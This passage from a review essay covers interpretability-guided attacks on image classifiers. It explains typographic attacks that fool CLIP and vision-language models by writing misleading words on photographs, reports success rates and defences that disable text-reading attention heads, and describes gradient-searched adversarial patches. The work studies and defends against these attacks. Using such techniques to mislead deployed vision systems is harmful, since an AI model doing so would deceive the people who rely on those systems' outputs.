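Even with a suitable measure, the resulting formula can be poor. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, point out that Mu and Andreas's formulas describe only the highest activations. Changing the 0.5% threshold changes the formula, and the network also uses lower activations in its decisions. IoU can also rise just because a formula is longer. For example, the formula for the "nobody" neuron also requires that the premise does not mention hair, which is probably a coincidence in the data. Keeping only ten candidates at each step of the search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, found a way to calculate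 the best formula and showed that 10% to 40% of earlier results fell short of it when the labelled concepts overlapped.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues measured how well descriptions predict a neuron's activation across all pictures, including those that barely activate it. In an automatic test on a late layer of ResNet-50, MILAN's descriptions had a correlation of 0.09 with the real activations, where 1 would be perfect. Mu and Andreas's formulas scored 0.14, and the best single-concept method scored 0.24. When people judged whether the described concept was present, the five most promising methods averaged between 0.12 and 0.19. Methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focused on the strongest activations and produced descriptions that were too specific.

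These scores may somewhat understate how useful Mu and Andreas's formulas are. The ResNet-50 had learned to recognise ImageNet's animals and objects, but the labelled concepts used in the formulas include few animal species. Oikarinen and colleagues say the formulas might do better on a network trained to recognise places, which is the kind Mu and Andreas attacked. An attacker also doesn't need a full description of a neuron. The igloo only had to activate its neuron strongly, and a formula that ignores weak activations can still predict strong ones.

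Descriptions of language-model neurons have similar problems. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL, all from the small fraction that scored highest on GPT-4's own test. Only 64% of the test inputs that matched a description activated the neuron, and only half of the inputs that activated the neuron matched its description. When the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its value from another input, they found little or none of the change in the model's answer that the description implied. Mu and Andreas avoided part of this problem by choosing neurons with large weights in the last step before the answer.

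Newer methods try to catch bad descriptions before anyone relies on them. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) adds a step that checks whether the proposed concept really activates the neuron. On two ImageNet classifiers, its descriptions matched the neurons' behaviour better than those of MILAN and five other methods. *LINE* (2026) has a language model revise its descriptions repeatedly, and reports scores of 0.94 to 1.00 for a selection of neurons. The test behind those scores uses generated pictures of the described concept, and Oikarinen, Yan and Weng found that such tests favour overly narrow descriptions. Rival descriptions of the same neurons also often scored above 0.9, so a high score is weak evidence that a description covers everything that activates the neuron.

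## Written words that fool CLIP

The attacks described so far required finding a suitable object and pasting it into a picture. An attacker can fool CLIP just by writing a word, which researchers call a typographic attack. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, learned from captions instead of a fixed list of classes, and in the process it learned to read text in pictures. It is the model that misidentified the apple with the handwritten "iPod" label.

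### How CLIP matches pictures with words

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text encoder that turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Each training batch contained 32,768 pictures with their texts. Training raised the cosine similarity between each picture and its own text, and lowered the similarity between that picture and the other texts in the batch.

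To classify pictures, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the sentence whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. The best version of CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly without being trained on ImageNet's labels.

Small changes in similarity can reverse the answer because CLIP multiplies the similarities by a factor of up to 100 before the softmax. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.25 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.21 with "a photo of a pizza". With a factor of 100, the scores are 25 and 21, and the probability of "dog" is 98%. If writing "pizza" on the photograph changes the similarities to 0.22 and 0.26, the probability of "pizza" becomes 98%.

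Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign, so reading presumably helped CLIP match captions to pictures. Radford and colleagues noticed early in CLIP's development that it was starting to read, and they measured this on five datasets. Without further training, CLIP recognised 90.0% of words cropped from photographs, but only 51.0% of street numbers. It was worse at handwritten digits than a very simple classifier that works directly on the pixels.

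CLIP's output also captured some of the meaning of text in images. Radford and colleagues rendered sentences from film reviews as images and trained a simple classifier on CLIP's output to judge whether each review was positive. The classifier was right 80.5% of the time, about as often as a basic method that received the text itself.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder, mostly in a medium-sized version. For each neuron, they looked at feature visualisations and at the photographs and images of English words that activated it most.

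One neuron in CLIP responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues call such neurons multimodal and compare them to neurons in the human brain that respond to photographs and drawings of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name. By contrast, a GoogLeNet neuron that detects people's faces hardly responds to drawings of faces or to text.

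CLIP has multimodal neurons for many other subjects. A neuron for yellow also fires for the words "banana" and "lemon", and a neuron for happiness fires for smiles and for the word "joy". In a sample of 50 neurons, the researchers could interpret 76% and could not explain 6%. The remaining 18% were polysemantic.

For a few neurons, they also studied weaker activations, which a list of the most activating pictures leaves out. They labelled more than 400 pictures that activated an "Africa" neuron to different degrees, without seeing how strongly each one activated it. Flags, country names and similar symbols activated the neuron most strongly, but the medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity.

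Neuron 1330, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, best explains typographic attacks. It responds to pictures of piggy banks and to the text "$$$". Writing dollar signs on a photograph of a dog makes the neuron fire, and CLIP classifies the dog as a piggy bank.

This can work because a linear probe, a simple classifier, scores each class by a weighted sum of CLIP's activations. Suppose the "dog" class gives a dog neuron a weight of 1, and the "piggy bank" class gives the finance neuron a weight of 0.9. A photograph of a dog activates the first neuron at 5 and the second at 0, so "dog" scores 5 and "piggy bank" scores 0. If adding dollar signs raises the finance neuron's activation to 8, the "piggy bank" score rises to 7.2, which exceeds the unchanged "dog" score of 5.

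These numbers are invented, and a real probe uses many more neurons. But Goh and colleagues also built a probe that used only three neurons per class on average, and its top five predictions included the correct class for 56.4% of ImageNet images. A single neuron can therefore supply much of the evidence for a class.

### Testing the words on a thousand photographs

Goh and colleagues began by sticking wrong labels on household objects, which often changed the classification. To measure how often the attack worked, they wrote a program that added the same text at the same eight positions in 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Without the text, a linear probe classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the top answer from another class to the target class.

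| Text added | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

In one example, the model's top answer for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. With "pizza" written on the photograph eight times, the top answer became "pizza", at 83.7%. Goh and colleagues report that their most successful attacks worked on 97% of pictures. They consider this competitive with adversarial patches, although the two attacks were tested on different models. Anyone with a pen can carry out a typographic attack, without the computer search needed to make a patch.

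The test is more convincing than most of the copy/paste experiments because it covered many photographs and gave the attacker only one attempt at each, whereas the best result for the activation atlas came from choosing the most effective corner and size. The eight pieces of text hide part of the picture, and a control with meaningless letters would have shown how much this matters. But hiding 7% of a photograph should produce many different wrong answers, so it probably doesn't explain why CLIP classified more than a third of a varied set of photographs as piggy banks.

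Another experiment avoids this problem because the text doesn't cover anything in the image. Goh and colleagues showed CLIP the names of colours printed in the wrong colour, such as the word "green" in red, and had it classify the colour of the print. CLIP's error rate was very high. People also make more mistakes, and respond more slowly, when the word and the colour conflict, which psychologists call the Stroop effect.

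### What a search through class names would have missed

Goh and colleagues found their attack texts in two ways, which allows a rough comparison between looking inside the model and trial and error. They found the attacks for "piggy bank", "waste container" and "Siamese cat" by inspecting neurons that seemed sensitive to text, and found "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library" through a brute-force search of ImageNet's class names for short names that worked as attacks.

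The search would certainly have missed "$$$" and "meow", because neither is part of a class name. It would probably have found "trash" if it had also tried synonyms and parts of names, because ImageNet's full label for the waste container class includes "trash can" and "trash bin". "Trash" was by far the most effective of the three texts suggested by neurons. "$$$" and "meow", the two that depended on inspecting the model's internals, had the lowest success rates in the table.

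Whether the neuron was needed also depends on whether we are looking for a new text or a new mistake. Writing "piggy bank" on the dog might have produced the same wrong answer as the dollar signs, and the search would not have tried it if it only considered short names. The neuron was needed to discover the effect of dollar signs, but perhaps not to discover that text can make CLIP mistake a dog for a piggy bank.

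A larger search could have tried words other than class names, just as pasting in every kind of object could have found the baseball. Writing each of 10,000 English words on 50 photographs would take only 500,000 runs. Those words would include "meow" and "trash", but probably not "$$$".

Knowing about the dollar signs is still useful. Price tags appear in many ordinary photographs, so dollar signs could cause mistakes without an attacker. A filter that looked only for class names would also miss them.

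Inspecting neurons can also lead to stranger hypotheses. The neuron behind the "trash" attack responds to necklaces as well. Another responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, apparently because the words look similar. One could therefore test whether a name badge with "Philip" on it makes CLIP more likely to place a photograph in the Philippines. Few people would think of that experiment after reading a list of classes. Goh and colleagues also found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning, which suggests that writing "pizza" in Chinese would not have worked.

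OpenAI also found more worrying associations in CLIP, including a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. These associations are reasons to test the model for harmful mistakes.

Inspecting single neurons can also miss what a model has learned. CLIP often recognises photographs taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI could not find a San Francisco neuron or break the concept down into simpler concepts. Anyone who looked only at neurons would not have thought of attacks that use the San Francisco concept.

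### Who noticed first

Goh and colleagues present the attack as a result of their work on neurons, writing that the neurons' strong response to text made them wonder whether handwriting could fool the model. Their author contributions statement suggests that the attack's history was less straightforward.

According to that statement, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read. He proposed researching typographic attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. Chelsea Voss then tested the attacks and confirmed that they worked. Gabriel Goh discovered the multimodal neurons, and he and Michael Petrov found the Spider-Man neuron by looking at the pictures that activated it.

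The paper on CLIP supports the first part of this account, since it describes how its developers noticed the model's reading ability during training and then measured it with ordinary tests. It is still unclear how the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. They might have seen it in the neurons or in the model's answers.

The typographic attack is weak evidence that inspecting neurons reveals unknown failures, because someone who knew that CLIP could read and had learned by matching pictures with text could have guessed that a misleading label would confuse it. Inspecting the neurons most clearly helped researchers choose particular texts and explain why they worked.

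Once people knew about the attack, they could study it without inspecting the model's internals. Later in March 2021, Noever and Miller Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tested the published model with words, concepts and icons and found further examples of false or absurd classifications. They concluded that CLIP tends to "read first, look later".

### Handwritten notes in real photographs

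Text added by a program is always sharp and easy to read, so researchers also collected photographs of objects with real labels. The early collections were small or repetitive. One had 110 photographs, another had 180 but only eight different words, and a third had 1,000 photographs of 100 kinds of object.

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) assembled a more varied set of photographs in *SCAM*. Nine people photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words.

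They also made two edited versions of every photograph. In one, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note, and in the other, they then put the same word back in a computer font. The blank note is a good control because it hides exactly as much of the scene as the note with writing, so any difference between the two must come from the writing.

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 CLIP-type models, which had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. Handwriting lowered their accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and computer text by 36. Larger notes did more damage. Larger models were no safer than small ones, but OpenAI's original CLIP models did much worse than the others at every size.

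Accuracy on the photographs with handwriting depended heavily on the training data, ranging from 68% to 92% across ten copies of one network, each trained on a different dataset. The copy trained on an unfiltered collection reached 89%, while the copy trained on a version filtered with OpenAI's CLIP, which scored how well each picture matched its caption, reached 71%. CLIP presumably gives a high score to a picture with its caption's words written on it, so the filter would keep many such pictures and teach the next model to rely on text as well.

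Westerhoff and colleagues also tested models that combine an image encoder with a language model and answer questions about pictures. They gave these models the same two choices.

| Model | Accuracy with blank note (%) | Accuracy with handwriting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L/14, 336 pixels) | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0 | 84.9 |
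| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Both LLaVA models use the CLIP encoder in the first row, so the encoder cannot explain the gap between them. Westerhoff and colleagues think a stronger language model can compensate for a weak encoder. When they replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had resisted typographic attacks better, they saw no clear improvement, and the model's overall performance fell.

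By 2025, the best models made few mistakes of this kind, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 with much stronger models. But the test was fairly simple, with one English word per photograph and one style of question. More elaborate text may still fool a model that resists the word "taxi".

The photographs also provide a check on the many experiments that use computer text instead of handwriting. Handwriting fooled the average model of CLIP's type on 359 photographs, and computer text fooled it on 341 of those, or 95%. For models that answer questions, handwriting worked on an average of 325 photographs, but computer text worked on only 201 of those, or 62%. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that computer text is a reliable substitute for handwriting. That seems right for average accuracy, but computer text is less reliable for predicting which photographs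 will fool a question-answering model.

### Switching off the parts that read

Since 2025, several groups have looked inside CLIP to repair this weakness. They already know which input causes the failure and search for the components responsible. If switching off those components makes the attack fail, that is stronger evidence about the mechanism than finding a neuron that responds to dollar signs.

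Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*) used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations in CLIP's last layer into 49,152 features. They selected features that were more active when photographs had text on them, added features that pointed in similar directions, and set all 495 features to zero. Accuracy on the set of 180 photographs rose from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points.

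Defense-Prefix, an earlier defence that inserts a learned token before the class name and does not change the image encoder, reached 83% on the same photographs. The two methods together reached 88%. On the two other sets of real photographs, the methods were within one point of each other. Removing selected features therefore worked about as well as a method that ignored the image encoder's internals.

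In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where text in a picture enters CLIP's summary of it. The versions of CLIP they studied divide a picture into square patches and collect information about the whole picture in a separate list of numbers called the class token. Components called attention heads each give every patch a weight and add information from the patches to the class token in proportion to these weights.

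Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much attention each head paid to it:

score = weight on patches with text ÷ weight on all patches

If a head gives three patches weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and only the third contains text, its score is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.6. The remaining weight of 0.5 goes to the class token itself. In the smallest model, only a few heads had unusually high scores, all in the second half of the network. Just after these heads, the word on the picture also became much easier to predict from the class token.

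The head with the highest score seems to respond to text in general. The researchers found watermarks or copyright notices in the unaltered ImageNet photographs whose patches it attended to more strongly.

To build the defence, a program switches off heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. It keeps a head off if this improves accuracy on pictures with misleading text. The program stops when accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have not helped. It switches off at most about a tenth of the heads.

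Across five CLIP models, this raised accuracy on the 1,000 real photographs by 12 to 17 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures usually changed by less than one point, and the largest loss was 1.7 points. Hufe and colleagues also gradually varied how much the selected heads attended to the patches, and the attack grew stronger or weaker in step with that attention. This is good evidence that the heads carry the misleading text to the class token.

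They also tested a version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions for melanoma detection. Misleading text on the picture reduced its accuracy by up to 22%. The defence recovered up to 19.3%, and on three of four datasets it also improved accuracy on pictures without added text. Medical classification requires little reading, so switching off the reading heads does almost no harm.

*Dyslexify* still needs labelled pictures to decide which heads to switch off. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose them without labels. The researchers split each head's output into features and collected the pictures that activated each feature. Pictures that activate a duck feature resemble one another, but those that activate a lettering feature may share only similar words, such as the brand names "Tamron" and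 "Tabor". The clarity score is the average cosine similarity between the pictures, and heads with unusually low scores are likely to be responding to text. A second score measures how much a feature's activation depends on patches where the researchers had placed text.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five CLIP models.

| Defence | Ordinary pictures | Set of 1,000 | Set of 180 | Set of 110 |
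|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| *Dyslexify* | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Text placement score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |

Both new scores are higher than those of the earlier defences on the two larger sets of photographs, but the margin depends on the figures used for *Dyslexify*. Hufe and colleagues had more data and reported 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% on the three sets. The 72.2% is higher than either new result, but that set has only 110 photographs, so a difference of one point is about one picture per model.

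Switching heads off permanently also affects pictures that contain no text. In the largest model, the clarity score method lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 2.9 points. Liu and colleagues reduced the drop to 0.4 points by switching off a head only when its output was unusually large, but this gave slightly weaker protection.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports larger reductions in a different test. Attacks had succeeded about 39% of the time with both large and small text, and adjusting the pathways that carry text cut this to 2.8% for large text and 1.6% for small. Changes to early layers also worked, even though Hufe and colleagues found that information about words appears mainly in the second half of the network. The two results are compatible if early layers detect letter shapes and later layers combine them into words.

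These defences may not stop an attacker who knows about them. Researchers normally test a defence with attacks designed to get around it, but Hufe and colleagues argue that this is not feasible here because an attacker cannot use gradients to optimise a written word. However, Goh and colleagues found six of their attacks without gradients, by trying out class names. An attacker could try many words, fonts and positions on the defended model and keep whatever worked. Hufe and colleagues also warn that someone could use their findings to design text that attracts more attention from the reading heads.

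The defences may also protect question-answering models less well than they protect CLIP. *Dyslexify* stops text from reaching the class token, but models such as LLaVA also take information directly from the patches, so the words can still reach the language model. Many applications require this, because users want these models to read signs and documents. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger language models were better at both reading text and ignoring a misleading note, which suggests that a model can become more robust without losing the ability to read.

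## Synthetic features that reveal which objects fool a classifier

The attacks based on an atlas or on single neurons started from the network's internals, and a person then thought of an object to paste in. Casper and colleagues worked in the opposite order in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (NeurIPS 2022). A computer search produced patches that fooled the classifier, and a person then examined the patches for anything that resembled a real object. This led the researchers to paste a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. An earlier version, *One Thing to Fool them All* (Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman, 2022), contains additional measurements.

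They compare their patches to mimicry in animals. The mimic octopus copies a sea snake's banded pattern but not its shape, and a ResNet-50, the classifier they attacked, labelled a photograph of a mimic octopus "sea snake" with 57% confidence. This mimicry is easy to describe in a few words, unlike most patches made by adjusting pixels.

### Searching inside an image generator

Casper and colleagues used BigGAN, a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture through a series of layers. Their program changes the activations in one of these layers instead of adjusting pixels, and the remaining layers turn the result into a picture. Because BigGAN learned from photographs, these changes tend to add feathers, stripes or coloured balls.

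The program still follows a gradient. It calculates how the classifier's score for the target class depends on each pixel of the patch, and how each pixel depends on the generator's activations. It repeats the calculation after each small change to the activations.

The researchers used the generator for three kinds of attack. In a patch attack, it draws a square that covers a sixteenth of a natural photograph. In a region attack, it draws a whole scene, and the program changes the activations for one part of the scene so that the new feature blends into its surroundings. For a "generalised patch" attack, the program compares such a scene before and after the change, cuts out the tenth of the pixels that changed most, and pastes them into other pictures. Patch attacks generally worked best.

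### The loss, term by term

The search looks for the change δ to the generator's activations that minimises this quantity, called the loss:

loss = average over x, t and l of [ L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target) + R(A(x, δ, t, l)) ]

Here x is a source image, t is a transformation such as a rotation, and l is the position of the patch. A combines these into an attacked image, and C is the classifier under attack. L is the cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that C gives to the target class. L is 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.1 when it is 90%, so lowering L pushes the classifier towards the target. R penalizes patches that look unrealistic or resemble the target.

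Brown and colleagues averaged over source images so that the patch would not depend on one background. Changes of colour, blurring, noise, rotation and perspective imitate the effects of printing and photographing a patch. Averaging over positions matters because some places in a picture are much more vulnerable than others. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) pasted ten patches at a dense grid of positions across 50,000 ImageNet photographs and found consistently vulnerable positions on a ResNet-50.

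The penalty R looks at the patch by itself. It uses a discriminator, a network trained to tell real pictures from generated ones, and a second classifier, C′:

R = discriminator's loss + entropy of C′'s answer − cross-entropy of C′ towards the target

The discriminator's loss is high when the patch looks fake. Entropy measures how widely C′ spreads its probability over the classes, so penalising it favours patches that look like one particular thing. Subtracting the cross-entropy favours patches for which C′ gives the target class a low probability. Without this last term, a search for "turtle" could produce a picture of a turtle. The search determines what the patch looks like instead, without anyone specifying it.

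Suppose that two patches both aim at "turtle". One looks like an owl and the other like a turtle, and the discriminator considers each 60% likely to be real. C′ is 90% confident about what each patch shows, and gives the owl patch a 0.1% probability of being a turtle. These invented figures lead to the following losses:

| | Owl patch | Turtle patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked classifier's probability of "turtle" | 90% | 95% |
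| Cross-entropy towards "turtle" | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Discriminator's loss | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Entropy of C′ | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Minus cross-entropy of C′ towards "turtle" | −6.91 | −0.11 |
| Total | −5.96 | 0.78 |

The search therefore ranks the owl higher, although the turtle patch fools the classifier slightly better. The real method weights each term of the penalty and adds another penalty to discourage fine-grained patterns. For C′, Casper and colleagues used networks trained to resist small perturbations, because these gave patches that seemed easier to interpret.

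The disguises were imperfect. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane (the bird), and the network classified it as one when given the patch as a full-sized picture. But the patch also had some of a pufferfish's colouring and pattern, which may stand out more when the patch is small and the crane's finer details disappear. The researchers add that the pufferfish features are much easier to spot after somebody has mentioned them.

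### Testing the disguised patches

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Casper and colleagues made 250 patches with the full method, each for a randomly chosen target class, and 250 with each of several reduced versions. Some versions dropped one term of the penalty. Another adjusted pixels directly instead of using the generator, and one did this without any penalty, which is the method of Brown and colleagues. All patches started from an image made by the generator, so the pixel-level ones also began with a disguise.

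They measured the strength of each attack by the classifier's average confidence in the target class when the patch appeared at random positions in random photographs. They measured the disguise by how confidently another classifier, Inception-v3, recognised some object in the patch. On average, the full method matched or beat the alternatives on both measures, except that dropping the discriminator gave better disguises but weaker attacks. In one of the better examples, a patch resembling a beer bottle produced an average confidence of 75.5% in "ring snake".

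Ordinary pictures of the target class barely worked as patches (a second version of the test gave an average confidence of 0.0018), so resembling the target is not enough at that size. These tests do not measure how well a person would understand the disguised patches, because they used Inception-v3 in place of human judges. Inception-v3 was trained on the same kind of photographs as the ResNet-50 and may make some of the same mistakes.

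The printed patches did less well. Casper and colleagues made another 100 patches with their method and 100 with the pixel-level method, then printed the ten from each set that had worked best on the computer. They photographed each patch beside nine household objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The network had recognised every object without a patch. Its confidence in the target class averaged 0.312 for their patches and 0.474 for the pixel-level ones.

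The difference is uncertain because results varied widely between photographs (the standard deviations were 0.318 and 0.423), and the researchers did no significance test because each patch appeared in nine photographs. Some attacks worked very well. In one, a printed owl beside a pair of jeans changed the classifier's answer from "jean", with 98% confidence, to "loggerhead", a sea turtle, with 93% confidence. The generator's advantage is that people can describe its patches, but these results give no reason to prefer it for someone who only wants to fool the classifier with a printed patch.

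### From coloured balls to a traffic light

For the copy/paste attacks, Casper and colleagues dropped the penalty R because the patches no longer needed to be disguised. They chose a source class and a target class, ran the search on pictures of the source class, and looked through the resulting patches for anything that resembled a natural object. The patches for bees contained coloured balls, which gave the researchers the idea for the traffic light that made the classifier 97% confident that one bee was a fly.

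Nobody had adjusted the traffic light to fool this network, so it could share a hidden pattern with the patches only by coincidence. Its success therefore suggests that the visible balls matter. The argument is slightly weaker because Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural patches for most attacks, and choosing the best of ten is itself a small search. That search is far less powerful than adjusting thousands of activations in a generator, so a hidden pattern remains unlikely. A more serious possibility is that some visible property other than the coloured balls fooled the network. A traffic light also has a dark, upright casing, and it covers part of the bee or the flower underneath. One test would be to paint the lamps grey, which would remove the colour and leave everything else in place. Another would be to paste in a few coloured marbles, which would add coloured balls without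 the casing.

The patches also depend on the class of the source image. When the researchers ran the search on photographs of traffic lights, again with "fly" as the target, the patches looked different from those made for bees. Pasting a bee into a traffic light scene then gave "fly". The researchers do not claim that this is really an adversarial attack, presumably because a bee looks rather like a fly anyway. A picture of a typical fly would be less informative here, because a bee already has wings and six legs, and adding more might do little to separate the two classes.

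### How much the chosen images prove

The researchers tested each natural patch on 50 photographs of the source class and showed the six on which it worked best. The January 2022 version reports results for three attacks, giving the average confidence in the target class across these six photographs before and after the patch was pasted in. The last column, calculated from those averages, shows by roughly what factor the odds of the target class increased.

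| Attack | Suspected feature | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee → fly | Traffic light | 29.8% | 86.6% | 15 |
| Indian → African elephant | Blue colouring | 43.7% | 72.6% | 3.4 |
| Puffer → lionfish | Butterfly wings | 2.0% | 46.5% | 44 |

Before anyone added a traffic light, the classifier already gave these bees an average 30% probability of being a fly. In that version, Casper and colleagues picked the six photographs with the highest final confidence in the target, which favours pictures that were already close to being misclassified. The same fifteenfold increase in odds would raise a bee with a 2% chance of being a fly to only about 24%, which is probably not enough to change the answer. By this measure, the puffer attack is the most impressive of the three, even though it ended with the lowest confidence. For the elephants, blue colouring seems to have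 changed a decision that was already nearly even.

Choosing both the object and the photographs also makes it easier to succeed by luck. Suppose an irrelevant object has a 5% chance of fooling the network on any given bee. The chance that it fools the network on at least six of 50 bees is under 4%. With ten irrelevant objects to choose from, the chance that at least one does so rises to about 32%, assuming they work independently. The real chance for an irrelevant object could be much lower than 5%, but the experiment did not measure it. Testing ten randomly chosen objects on the same 50 bees would have done so.

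Pasting an example of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 50 bee images would take only 50,000 runs and might also have found the baseball. "Traffic light" is one of the classes, so this test would probably have found the traffic light and ranked it against 999 other objects. It could have missed the blue colouring, which is not a class, unless one of the pasted objects was blue.

Casper and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept and propose a more rigorous one with human participants. On their code page, they warn that success varies and advise users to run multiple trials. Multiple trials also help with interpreting the patches, because a motif that returns in several independent searches is less likely to be an accident. They were also working on a way to search for natural objects without a person, which led to the later method SNAFUE.

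### The comparison with feature visualisation

Casper and colleagues compared their patches with a simpler method inspired by the activation atlas. They used feature visualisation to generate six pictures for each source class and each target class, and looked in them for the properties that had led to their own attacks. They found no more blue in the pictures of African elephants than in those of Indian elephants, so this method would not have suggested the blue object.

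They also looked for traffic lights in the pictures of flies. In the January 2022 version, they judged it plausible that some features resemble traffic lights, but in the final paper they found only limited evidence of this. Either way, the people judging the resemblance already knew that traffic lights fooled the classifier, and nobody measured how often a person without that knowledge would think of one.

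The comparison also leaves out much of what made the atlas useful. Carter and colleagues found the baseball by comparing how strongly activations from real photographs supported each of two classes. The elephants therefore illustrate a weakness of visualising one class at a time, but they don't show that the new method beats an atlas.

The search also showed that the network associates barber-pole stripes with "barbershop", which is reasonable, and a particular skin colour with "bikini", which is a harmful bias. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that feature visualisation of one class could have found both. They claim an advantage for pairs of similar classes, where what matters is the difference a feature makes to a picture of the source class.

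### Interpretability, or a gradient attack with a better search space?

People in these experiments saw only the generated images, not the ResNet-50's neurons. The program used the network's weights to calculate gradients, as every gradient attack does. On this view, the generator only restricts the search to images that people can describe. Some of what they describe may come from the generator, because BigGAN can produce only what it has learned to produce. For the same reason, the patches cannot reveal a weakness that depends on features BigGAN can't generate.

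The attack can also work without access to the network under attack. Casper and colleagues made patches that fooled a group of seven other networks, then tested them on the ResNet-50. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction made the ResNet-50 give the target class an average confidence of more than 10%. Their success cannot depend on information from inside the ResNet-50, although the patches may exploit weaknesses that the networks share.

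A deeper objection is that "Traffic lights make bees look like flies" describes only inputs and outputs. It does not identify the neurons responsible or explain why training produced the mistake, so it gives researchers no way to predict related failures or test a cause. If someone found, say, a neuron that responded to both coloured lamps and the eyes of flies, they could predict that other pictures with large, coloured eyes would also be misclassified, and could switch the neuron off to test the idea.

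Casper and colleagues count a tool as helping people interpret a network if it lets them predict when the network will fail. In their example, a person looked at some patches, hypothesised about coloured balls and predicted that an object nobody had optimised would cause the same mistake. A gradient attack alone provides no such prediction about new objects. This standard is stricter than asking whether an explanation seems convincing, which is how people have often judged pictures of neurons.

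Sceptics also have to explain why researchers generally count feature visualisation as interpretability, since it uses nearly the same gradient method. Its target is usually a neuron in the middle of the network, but it can be a class output, as in the comparison with the elephants. It is hard to see why a picture that maximises the "fly" output on a blank background should count as interpretability if a patch that maximises it on a photograph of a bee does not.

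The procedure combines a gradient attack with interpretation. Making the patch is the attack, and by itself it teaches a researcher little about the network except that the patch works. Guessing at traffic lights and testing the guess is interpretation of the network's behaviour, but not of its mechanism. A correct description of the behaviour may be all a tester needs to find failures, but understanding the mechanism would be more useful for repairing them or predicting how far they extend.

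The patches can also help repair the network in a cruder way, through adversarial training, which means training it on attacked pictures with the correct labels. Casper and colleagues did this for five pairs of similar classes, three of which (whale and shark, frying pan and wok, snorkel and scuba diver) also appeared in the work on activation atlases. Half of the 1,024 pictures for each pair were unaltered, and both classes included attacked pictures, so the network could not use the presence of a patch to tell the classes apart. Accuracy on the two-class task rose by an average of 42 percentage points across three types of attack, and by 60 points for patches.

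Nobody had to understand the patches to achieve this, which favours the view that they are simply useful attacks. But the test used pictures made to fool the original network, and a new search against the retrained one might find other weaknesses. A person who had learned something general from the old patches should be able to guess some of these weaknesses in advance. The human study that Casper and colleagues propose could test this by checking whether people who have seen the patches choose better objects to paste in than people who have seen only the two class names.

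## SNAFUE: automating the search for natural objects that fool a classifier

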